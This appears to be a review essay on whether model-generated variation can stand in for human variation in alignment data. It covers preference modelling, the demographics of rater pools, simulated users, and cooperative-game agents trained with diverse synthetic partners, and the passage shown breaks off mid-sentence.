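# Can synthetic diversity substitute for real human diversity in alignment data?

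## What does variation between people add to alignment data?

Alignment data are the judgments, conversations and attacks that developers use to train or test whether an AI system behaves as people want. Nearly all of it once came from people, but developers now generate a growing share with language models, which grade other models' answers, play the part of users, or search for prompts that make a system misbehave. Generated data are cheap and available in any quantity, but a generated population may vary less than people do in taste, skill and patience, or vary in other ways. Synthetic diversity is the variation among generated agents, annotators and users that stand in for different people. Whether it can replace human diversity depends on what variation between people contributes to training.

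### Preference data and three human roles

The best-known use of alignment data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then show people two or more answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they tune the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model. A preferred answer only has to be better than the others shown, and all of them may be wrong. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce these ratings to a simple choice between answers before training.

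Human preference data are expensive. Lambert treats a six-week contract worth about $500,000 as small. Generated text has largely replaced human-written example answers, but the evidence on preference data is mixed. Academic comparisons find that AI labels perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. Lambert also lists as an open question whether disagreement between raters is noise or signal.

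Rating is one of three roles that people fill. Raters decide what counts as a better answer, but clients and project managers often choose which values the labels should follow, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out. Instructions to raters can therefore remove some of the variation between them before it reaches the data.

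Unlike a rater with unusual tastes, who changes the score of an answer, a conversation partner with unusual habits changes which situations the assistant encounters. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) treats the user as part of the assistant's environment, where the user determines what comes next, given the conversation so far and the assistant's latest reply. Real users rephrase confusingly, skip steps and lose their temper, and an assistant that has practised only with orderly users has never had to respond to that.

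Adversaries look for inputs that make a model behave badly. Ziems and colleagues describe safety workers who expose harms before release, which often involves long exposure to disturbing material. Sparing people that exposure is a reason to automate the job, apart from cost. Unusual people matter most in this role because one attack that nobody else thought of can be enough to reveal a failure.

### A population of hidden types

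One formal picture fits all three roles. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, give each human teammate in a cooperative game a hidden type z, which stands for style, skill, reaction speed and the like. The human population is a distribution D over types. If V_z(π) is the expected reward of policy π (the system's way of acting) when it works with a person of type z, training should look for

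π* = argmax over π of E_{z ~ D} [ V_z(π) ],

the policy with the highest average reward across the population. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the same device for raters. Their z is "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgment but that the reward model never receives. The rater's identity is the obvious case. For adversaries, z can stand for what an attacker knows and tries.

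A synthetic population replaces D with another distribution, D'. Suppose 70% of users are patient and 30% are curt. One policy scores 10 with patient users and 0 with curt ones, and a second policy scores 8 with both. Across real users, the first policy averages 7 and the second averages 8. If every simulated user is patient, the averages become 10 and 8, and training selects the first policy. The objective doesn't penalise that policy's failure with curt users because D' gives them no weight.

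With the same numbers, D' need not be exact, because training picks the right policy as long as more than 20% of the simulated users are curt. Moderately wrong proportions may therefore be harmless, but if a type of user is missing, training puts no pressure on the system to serve it. The system may still cope with people unlike any it trained with, because skills carry over. Training doesn't ensure this, though, and only a trial with such people can show whether the system copes.

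### What a pairwise choice hides

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that turns choices between pairs into scores. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. When many raters compare the same pair, the best fit sets the predicted probability of choosing A equal to the share of raters who chose A. The score gap is then ln(share for A / share for B).

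Three different populations can produce the same fitted gap between A and B, ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. In the first, 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. In the second, everyone wavers, choosing A 60% of the time. In the third, 20% always choose A, and the other 80% have no preference but toss a coin because they have to give an answer.

| Population | Share choosing A | Fitted gap | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees |
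|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always A, 40% always B | 60% | 0.41 | 48% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses A six times in ten | 60% | 0.41 | 48% | 48% |
| 20% always A, 80% toss a coin | 60% | 0.41 | 48% | 40% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no analysis of anonymous forced choices can tell such populations apart. Asking each rater the same question twice can show how much of the disagreement is lasting. They define persistent disagreement as the variance across people of each person's average choice, with A counted as +1 and B as −1. This equals twice the gap between the last two columns, and is 0.96 in the first population, zero in the second and 0.16 in the third. A "no preference" button would identify the coin-tossers directly. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their type is fixed, so a rater who remembers the first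 answer will look more consistent than they are.

Developers should treat the three populations differently. They have reason to give people different answers when the split between them is lasting, to average people's choices when they waver, and to ask more questions when people are indifferent but were forced to choose. Even asking repeatedly recovers only one number per comparison, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result that recovering the whole mix of types requires rankings of three or more answers.

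Pooling also determines whose preferences prevail. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by the average share of comparisons each one wins, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users come mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that leaving it out makes 80% of users one point better off and the other 20% ten points worse off. Answers that omit it would win four comparisons in five, yet users would be 1.2 points worse off on average.

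Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the pooled scores as the utilities of a "mythical" user. They measure the resulting loss as distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained policy delivers. For RLHF, worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to β, the parameter that sets how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. It can grow exponentially in β when training must keep the model close to its starting point. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. These bounds cover all possible populations, and distortion in a real one may be much lower. Still, the fitting step can discard what varied raters contributed, so recruiting them does not guarantee a model that serves a varied population.

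Even a pooled reward model uses disagreement between raters, to estimate how strongly they prefer one response to another. An AI annotator that prefers A in 95% of repeated trials yields a reward gap of ln(19) = 2.94, seven times the human figure, and one that always prefers A pushes the gap up without limit. Both annotators rank A and B correctly but greatly overstate the strength of the preference, so tuning will push the model harder towards A than the raters' choices justify.

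### Ways to match a human population

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define the diversity of a simulation as the extent to which it matches the variation of the people it simulates. A simulation can match that variation in one way without matching it in others. Suppose 70% of people answer 2 and 30% answer 8 on a survey question with a scale from 0 to 10. The mean is 3.8, an answer nobody gave, and the standard deviation is 2.75.

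In one synthetic population, everyone answers 3.8. In a second, the real answers are randomly assigned to the simulated people, so each person may get somebody else's answer. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) uses this kind of shuffle to distinguish matching the distribution of answers from matching each individual's answer.

| Kind of match | What has to agree | Everyone answers 3.8 | Real answers, shuffled |
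|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | The mean for each question | Yes | Yes |
| Spread | How widely answers differ, and in what shape | No (0 against 2.75) | Yes |
| Links between answers | Which answers go together across questions | No | Only if whole answer sheets change hands |
| Stability over time | How often a person repeats an answer | No, it never varies | Only if both rounds of answers move together |
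| Individual fidelity | Each person's own departure from the average | No | No |
| Coverage | Share of real people with a synthetic answer within one point | 0% | 100% |

The usual measure of error doesn't distinguish these two populations, because the constant answer and the random shuffle both miss by 2.52 points on average. A population in which everyone answers 2 does better than both, with an average miss of 1.8 points and the exact answer for 70% of people, though it carries no information about any of them. Ahn and colleagues found six studies that compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. All six relied on averaged error or agreement, and none reported the obvious baseline of predicting the average human answer for everyone. A sound test of whether predictions match individuals first subtracts that average from both the predicted and the real answers,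 then checks whether the remaining differences agree.

A model can come close to the human average while giving nearly the same answer for every simulated person. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports a model whose mean on one survey item was 1.99, compared with 2.07 for the 30 people who answered it. The standard deviation of its simulated people's average answers was only 0.07, compared with 0.83 for the humans. Simulated people can also be too typical. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), synthetic respondents stuck more closely than real people did to the answers expected of their kind of person, and their answers correlated only weakly with those of the individuals they represented.

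In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) count a synthetic population as a failure if it is steadier or tidier than people are. They cite an experiment in which people's ratings of their life as a whole and of one part of it correlated at about .32 when the questions came in one order and .67 in the other. Simulated respondents whose answers were unaffected by question order would miss a real effect.

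Simulations are also limited by how inconsistently people answer. Using a survey that asked people the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61% of the variance in departures from the average was stable and the rest was noise. Test-retest reliability, the agreement between a person's two answers, is therefore a fairer ceiling than perfect prediction.

Unlike the other measures, coverage ignores proportions. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) introduced it. In the version in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), a real data point counts as covered if at least one generated point lies within a certain distance of it, which is set by the real point's nearest real neighbours. In the example above, a single simulated 8 among a thousand simulated 2s would cover everyone. A simulated population full of behaviour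 that no human shows can also still score 100%.

### Which uses need which match

A pooled reward model needs data with the right share of people preferring each answer. When people choose between two answers, that share also determines the spread. On a graded scale, the average rating doesn't determine the spread, so a developer who wants to know whether an answer divides people needs data on the spread too. The developer also needs to know whether each person's ratings are stable, to tell lasting disagreement from wavering. An assistant that infers a user's tastes from a few earlier answers relies on how people's answers to different questions are related. Only a system that stands in for a particular person, for instance by filling in ratings a user never gave, needs synthetic answers that match that person's own.

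Practice partners, simulated users and red teams (people or programs that look for a model's failures) depend first on covering the full range of people. *Persona Generators* (2026) similarly argues that matching a population's proportions suits products built for the average user, but stress tests need the rare types that such matching barely represents. The paper adds that developers can always resample a population with full coverage to fit any target proportions. That is true, but they must know those proportions, which come from human data.

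Kutzner and colleagues, several of whom work for a synthetic-respondent company, sort the uses of synthetic survey samples by how much each requires of the sample. Exploratory use generates hypotheses or checks the wording of questions. Substitutive use replaces people with the sample in a comparison, and predictive use forecasts how a population will respond to something new. They complain that researchers often cite evidence from exploratory work to support forecasts.

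### The test of substitution

All these kinds of match compare a synthetic population with a real one. A developer also wants to know how well a system that learned from the synthetic population will work with people. The test of substitution measures this directly by training a system on synthetic variation and then evaluating it with real people.

Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users, keeping the starting model, scoring rubric and judges the same. Then 283 people talked with the resulting assistants and chose between them. One assistant earned higher rewards from its simulated user during training but showed no measurable gain with people. A test against the same simulated user would have hidden this failure.

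The same test works for the other roles. Developers can train one model on AI labels and another on human labels, then let people choose between their answers. They can pair a game-playing agent with human teammates, or train a model to resist generated attacks and then invite people to attack it. Without a comparison system trained on human data, each of these trials can show only that synthetic data is better than no training at all.

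The people in such a trial are a sample, and averaging their results can hide a type of person the synthetic data missed. The win rates in Suh and colleagues' user study have margins of error of about four percentage points. If a new assistant did as well as the old one for 95% of users but lost every comparison among the other 5%, its overall win rate would fall from 50% to 47.5%, which is within that margin. Kutzner and colleagues ask researchers to name the subgroups that matter before validating a synthetic population and to report results for each. That requires recruiting enough people from each subgroup to detect a failure.

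## How varied are the people behind today's human alignment data?

Any comparison between synthetic and human data depends on who supplied the human data. Few people supplied it for the first widely used assistants. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the public documents of six families of language models for details of their raters. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Just over half lived in South-East Asia and 17% in the United States, three-quarters were under 35, and about 90% had a university education. OpenAI chose them partly for how closely their labels and rankings matched those of its own researchers, which removed some disagreement before the work began.

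Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) dataset came from crowd workers in the United States, 68% of them White. Hoping for more varied data, Anthropic didn't screen them for agreement and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, but it favoured the most prolific workers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report that only 115 annotators made the dataset's 169,352 comparisons, an average of nearly 1,500 each.

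Google's annotator pools had similar limits. *LaMDA* (2022), which describes an early Google chatbot, reports that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among its crowd workers and that the workers may not have reflected the chatbot's users. For DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), all the annotators lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, and 81% were White.

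Opening the work to volunteers brought in far more people, but not an even mix. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated in 35 languages, mostly English and Spanish. Of the 270 annotators who answered a survey on the project's Discord chat server, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. They made up only about 2% of the volunteers, so the survey may describe the most active members better than the rest. A few heavy users also contributed a large share of the data, so the headcount overstates the variety of tastes in it.

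### Datasets built for breadth

Three later projects set out to recruit varied people. One of them, *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), studied judgments of safety. Raters read conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, then answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. A "yes" to any question made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". Most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to compare groups. In DICES-350, one part of the dataset, every rater judged all 350 conversations.

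In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people talk live with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, but the instructions steered some conversations towards personal values or controversial subjects. Participants rated up to four opening answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and each rating is linked to the rater's profile. One sample roughly matches the British census on age, gender and ethnicity, and another roughly matches the American census. All participants were English-speaking crowd workers, and as a group they still leaned White, Western and educated.

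Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built the Community Alignment dataset, in which 66% of the comparisons are not in English. Annotators chose the best of four answers, and many of them judged the same prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt.

| Dataset | People | Where they came from | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | United States | 1 |
| OpenAssistant | Over 13,500 | Worldwide | Several |
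| DICES-990 | 173 | United States and India | 60–70 |
| DICES-350 | 123 (104 after quality checks) | United States | 123 (104 after checks) |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

### Disagreement between groups and within them

Model rankings in PRISM depend on who rates the models. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, LLaMA 7B fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of these shifts may be chance, because random samples of 100 people barely separated the top ten models.

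People in the same country also differed. Americans in the study would choose the most popular model's answer 45% of the time if they saw it beside answers from three other models picked at random, compared with 25% by chance. Participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They agreed less about whether alignment with values matters, which had an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

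DICES-350 allows a direct comparison of disagreement within and between groups. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

The researchers measured agreement among the members of each group on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then used a matching measure for agreement between the group's members and everyone else.

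| Group in DICES-350 | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Latine | 0.215 | 0.189 |
| Black | 0.193 | 0.181 |
| Multiracial | 0.153 | 0.168 |
| Asian | 0.145 | 0.166 |
| White | 0.145 | 0.159 |

Agreement was low everywhere, and members of three of the five groups agreed slightly more with outsiders than with one another. Alpha may exaggerate the disagreement, since other measures gave higher agreement, but the gap between the two columns is small in every row. Age and gender on their own made no significant difference. Combining race with gender showed more variation. White men, of whom only nine took part, agreed more with one another (0.218) than with others (0.173), while White women agreed less with one another (0.114) than with others (0.152).

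Most of the disagreement in these data therefore lies within demographic groups. A pool with one person from each group would miss much of it, and so would a synthetic population that reproduced only the differences between groups.

Replacing the crowd with an expert also changes the safety labels. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of the DICES-350 conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert called the conversation unsafe and most of the crowd called it safe.

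Some of this variation is not worth copying. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding a real opinion, or make one up on the spot. In two preference datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A synthetic population that perfectly matched the raw human data would reproduce these errors.

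### Varied raters, similar answers

Recruiting varied people achieves little if all the answers they see are alike. Suppose a rater's score for an answer is q + z·v, where q is its general quality, v is how traditional its values are, and z is how much this rater likes traditional values (negative for someone who dislikes them). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rater's choice between A and B depends on the difference:

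(q_A − q_B) + z·(v_A − v_B).

If both answers express the same values, v_A − v_B is zero and z has no effect on the choice. A devout rater and a secular one will then make the same choices on average, and no analysis can recover the difference between them.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They measured values on two dimensions that account for much of the variation in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the five Community Alignment countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing.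 Every request came with an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model and three hand-picked answers, two expressing opposite values and one balanced. Choosing the secular or self-expression answer scored 1, the balanced one 0.5 and the opposite one 0.

In every country, people's average scores centred near "balanced", but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. Twenty-one language models then answered the same requests, and GPT-4o judged which values each answer expressed. In English, nearly all the models' averages fell into the secular, self-expression combination, and they matched only 41% of people.

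The 41% figure is rough. The researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted everyone at or above both as matched, including people far more secular than any model. On the other hand, their main analysis excluded every case where someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, so it left out the times people preferred what a model would normally write.

During data collection, annotators usually compare at most four answers at a time. When the researchers drew four answers independently from one model, only 15% of sets contained a traditional answer and 30% a survival-oriented one, averaged across models. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, didn't reliably widen the range of values.

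Asking one model to write all four answers together and telling it to make them "represent diverse values" did help. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose to 53%.

To test whether models could learn from more varied answers, the researchers took PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o choose between answers, always favouring one of the four values. They trained Llama models on these choices. When the answers were PRISM's originals, which came from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat their starting versions only about half the time, as expected if they had learned nothing about the value. When the answers were negatively correlated ones from a single model, they won about 70–90% of the time.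 Because GPT-4o both made the training choices and scored the results, the experiment shows that the preference became learnable, but not that people with traditional values would like the resulting assistant.

In Community Alignment, synthetic diversity supports human diversity instead of replacing it, because a model widens the range of answers and people still choose among them. But raters can't choose a view that never appears in the model's answers. One way around this is to let raters rewrite an answer, as both Anthropic and Meta have done in some of their data collection.

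### What laboratories disclose

It is hard to say how varied the raters of current commercial models are, because after 2022 major developers virtually stopped reporting who their annotators were or how they trained them (*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, 2025). Chalkidis found that most of the detail about raters comes from the earliest documents. OpenAI published nothing further about its raters' backgrounds in its reports from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but not how many people made them, and said that most of Llama 3's post-training data came from models. Anthropic says it works with several data-work companies, whose workers choose between answers, grade them and probe for weaknesses.

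*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose, including their data sources and their instructions to data workers. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may reflect new scoring criteria and newly added companies. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. In the 2024 edition, several companies stated that they used no human labour to create training data.

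### The case for synthetic data, and the reply

These facts support an argument for synthetic data. The realistic alternative is often a few dozen or a few hundred people who are young, educated and concentrated in a few countries. Such a pool may include no elderly villagers or devout Hindus, but a developer can ask a model for their views. Zhang and colleagues' results lend this argument some support, since the models could express traditional values when asked but didn't by default.

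Relying on a narrow group of people can also leave others less satisfied with the model chosen. Kirk and colleagues simulated this by letting small groups of PRISM participants pick one model for everybody. When 100 American men chose, the population tended to be less satisfied than when 100 representative Americans did. When 100 White Americans chose, average satisfaction was no lower, but non-White participants were less satisfied.

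Developers can widen a narrow pool of annotators for less than they might expect. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £16,000 for all 1,500 people, before platform fees and staff. That is a small fraction of the $500,000 that Lambert considers a modest data contract. But the money bought a wider range of people, not a large dataset. Llama 2 used about fifty times as many comparisons. How small a human sample can be when synthetic data supplies the volume is a separate question.

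Developers can also measure the gaps in a human pool and partly correct them, if they record who the raters are. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends poststratification, which gives more weight to people from under-represented groups. If the target population is half male, a pool that is 89.1% male needs a weight of about 0.56 on each man's judgments and 4.6 on each other person's. Such uneven weights make the average less precise. If opinions vary equally in both groups, 1,000 such raters yield an average only as precise as one from about 390 people drawn in the right proportions.

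Weighting can't represent a group that has no members in the pool. If a group has only a few members, weighting uses their answers to stand for many people's, which is risky when members of a group disagree as much as they did in DICES. A synthetic population could fill those gaps only if its answers resembled those of the missing people, and checking that requires asking some of them. Whether AI annotators disagree as people do also needs to be tested.

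## Can game-playing agents learn to work with people from simulated partners alone?

The best evidence that simulated variation can replace human variation comes from cooperative games. Both players want the same thing and the score measures how well they did, so an agent needs no data on what people value and only has to cope with the different ways they play. Researchers can also test the substitution easily, by training an agent with simulated partners and then having strangers play with it online.

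### Why self-play fails with strangers

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the simplified version of the video game Overcooked that most of this research uses. Two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, then put the soup in a dish and deliver it, which earns the pair 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of it, but the cooks can't talk to each other.

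Five standard kitchens pose different problems. In Cramped Room the cooks easily collide. In Forced Coordination a counter separates them, and neither can finish a soup alone. In Coordination Ring they walk around a central counter and block each other unless both go in the same direction. Going clockwise is a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate that work only if both partners use the same one.

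Self-play, which means training an agent only with copies of itself, has produced agents that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft, but it works badly in Overcooked. Carroll and colleagues use two tiny games to explain why. In both, the agent assumes that the other player will play perfectly, which is safe with an opponent but not with a partner. In the competitive game, the agent picks a move that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it picks the move that could earn the pair 8 points, but they get 1, the worst possible result, if the partner makes a mistake.

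Cooperative self-play also stops exploring early. Once two copies of an agent have found a convention that works, neither gains by trying another one alone, as Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. In a competitive game, by contrast, each copy keeps looking for weaknesses in the other.

The resulting agents had rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents used only the top one, and stood waiting for its soup while their human partner filled the other. In Coordination Ring, they kept bumping into their partner until the person gave way. Training a group of agents together didn't solve the problem, because agents rewarded for working with one another tend to end up playing alike.

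Carroll and colleagues instead used human data. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and split the recordings in half. They then trained a model on each half by behavioural cloning, which teaches a model to imitate recorded human actions. A new agent trained with one of these models as its partner, while the other model, called the human proxy, stood in for people in tests.

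The new agent, trained with the clone, did far better with the proxy than self-play agents did. Sixty people then played, each with only one type of agent. The new agent scored higher than its rivals in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people learn an agent's habits and work around them, which the proxy can't do.

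The clone may have helped because it played like a person, or because it was more erratic than a self-play agent and so led its partner into more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely. But they accepted that training across a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance, in which case the variety would not have to come from people.

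### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested this idea at DeepMind. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), has four steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. They differ only in their random seed, which sets a neural network's starting weights, but that is enough for them to settle on different conventions.
2. Keep three saved copies, or checkpoints, of each agent: one from before training, one from the point where it earned half its final score, and one from the end. This gives 96 partners, from useless to expert, at no extra training cost.
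3. Freeze all 96, so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool.

If J(π, π_i) is the expected team score when the new agent π plays with partner π_i, the last step looks for

π* = argmax over π of (1/96) Σ_i J(π, π_i).

This is the same objective as for a population of hidden types, except that 96 simulated types replace the human distribution. A partner's type is its convention and skill level. Freezing the partners matters because they would otherwise keep learning and adapt to the new agent, which would then have less need to adapt to them.

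Strouse and colleagues tested which kind of variety helped by removing the early checkpoints, varying the partners' neural networks (in width and in whether they had memory), or doing both. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game with three kinds of partner that the agents had not trained with.

| Partner in the test | FCP | Without past checkpoints | With varied networks | Varied networks, no past checkpoints |
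|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents acting at random | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Past checkpoints made the largest difference. Without them, deliveries with the human proxy fell by more than half, and the agent could barely work with a random partner. Varied networks didn't help when the checkpoints were included, but made up part of the loss when the checkpoints were removed.

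A second experiment varied the number of self-play agents while keeping three checkpoints of each. With four agents, FCP made 8.4 deliveries with the human proxy. This rose to 10.6 with 32 agents, but only to 10.8 with 128. Even the four-agent version, trained with 12 partners of mixed skill, did better than the agent trained with 32 experts that had different conventions, which made 4.7 deliveries. In this game, varying partners' skill mattered more than varying their conventions.

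The word "skill" may overstate what the early checkpoints supplied. People in the study spent much of each game standing still, which fully trained self-play agents rarely do. An agent that had practised with ineffective partners had at least learned to carry on when its partner did nothing. A third of FCP's training partners were untrained networks, and no person plays like one. The population was unrealistic in both its behaviour and its proportions, but the agent still learned what it needed. This fits the view that practice partners need to cover the range of things people might do more than they need to imitate people accurately.

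### The trial with people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people in the United States, who each played 20 one-minute games with agents in a shuffled order. After every two games, they said which of the last two partners they preferred. FCP delivered significantly more soups with people than agents trained by self-play, agents trained together as a group, or an agent trained with a cloned human partner using Carroll and colleagues' method. Removing the past checkpoints hurt performance with people as well.

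Participants also preferred FCP to every other agent, although its lead over the agent trained on cloned human play was only just significant (p = 0.047). In kitchens with two pots, FCP was also closer to people in how evenly it used them. The difference in use between the two pots was 11 percentage points for FCP and 14 for people, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

This is a success for synthetic diversity, because the synthetic system beat one trained on human data. But the human data was limited, since Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, and used half of them to train a single clone. The human-data system therefore trained with one imitation of a few players, compared with 96 varied partners for the synthetic system. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining human-like play with diversity, for instance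 by training with several different clones.

FCP's training used no human play, but a small sample of it helped the team decide how much synthetic variety to include. The other half of the recordings went into the human proxy, and the team chose a population of 32 because scores with that proxy levelled off there. Strouse and colleagues add that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population before random seeds produced enough different strategies.

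### Rewarding agents for being different

Later methods try to get more variety out of fewer partners by building it into the training objective. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward each partner for doing what the rest of the population seldom does. Their method, MEP, first averages the action probabilities of all n partners in a given situation s:

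π̄(a|s) = (1/n) Σ_i π_i(a|s).

The entropy of this average, H(π̄) = −Σ_a π̄(a|s) log π̄(a|s), is highest when the population as a whole spreads itself evenly over the possible actions. To raise it, each partner trains on the game's reward plus a bonus:

R(s, a) − α log π̄(a|s),

where α sets the weight of variety against points. Suppose that at some spot in the kitchen four partners out of five always turn left and the fifth always turns right. Turning left then earns a bonus of 0.22α, and turning right earns 1.61α.

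MEP also makes the final agent practise more often with difficult partners. An agent that maximises its average score may do so by excelling with easy partners and neglecting difficult ones, just as an assistant can serve patient users well and fail curt ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore raise the probability of picking a partner as the team's score with that partner falls. If the probability were proportional to 1/score, a partner with whom the agent scores 50 would come up four times as often as one with whom it scores 200. In practice, they use the partners' ranks, which makes training more stable.

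When paired with a human proxy, MEP beat self-play and FCP in all five kitchens, even though it used a population of five and FCP used ten. Both the bonus and the extra practice with difficult partners contributed. With real players, MEP had the highest average score of the agents compared, about the same as two people playing together. The self-play scores in that comparison came from Carroll and colleagues' earlier trial, which used different players recruited at a different time.

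Trajectory Diversity, or TrajeDi, which Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compares whole games instead of single actions. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the population's average behaviour minus the average entropy of its members:

JSD = H( (1/n) Σ_i π_i(τ) ) − (1/n) Σ_i H( π_i(τ) ),

where π_i(τ) is the probability that partner i plays out the sequence of moves τ. The partners and the final agent, BR (for "best response"), learn together. As *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) sets it out, training maximises

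J(BR) + α·JSD + Σ_i [ J(BR, π_i) + J(π_i) ],

where J with a single name in brackets is a self-play score. The partners must play well with their own copies and with the final agent while differing from one another.

A single choice between left and right shows how MEP's measure differs from TrajeDi's:

| Two simulated partners | Population entropy (MEP) | Jensen–Shannon divergence (TrajeDi) |
|---|---|---|
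| Both always go left | 0 | 0 |
| Both toss a coin | 0.69 | 0 |
| One always goes left, the other always right | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Population entropy can't distinguish partners with different habits from partners who are all equally erratic. Preference data has the same weakness when it mixes lasting disagreement with wavering. MEP's populations did include erratic partners. Zhao and colleagues describe one that throws an onion into a random spot. Practising with such partners may still help an agent, as practising with FCP's untrained partners did, but it doesn't teach the agent to recognise a stable habit and adapt to it. Even so, MEP outscored TrajeDi with both the human proxy and people.

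### Penalising partners that work well together

Both measures can also reward differences that don't matter. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes two teams that divide the cooking in the same way but walk by different routes. The teams would score just as well if they swapped members, but a measure based on actions or routes would count them as entirely different.

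Sarkar and colleagues judge a set of partners D by whether it contains a good match for each player that the agent might meet:

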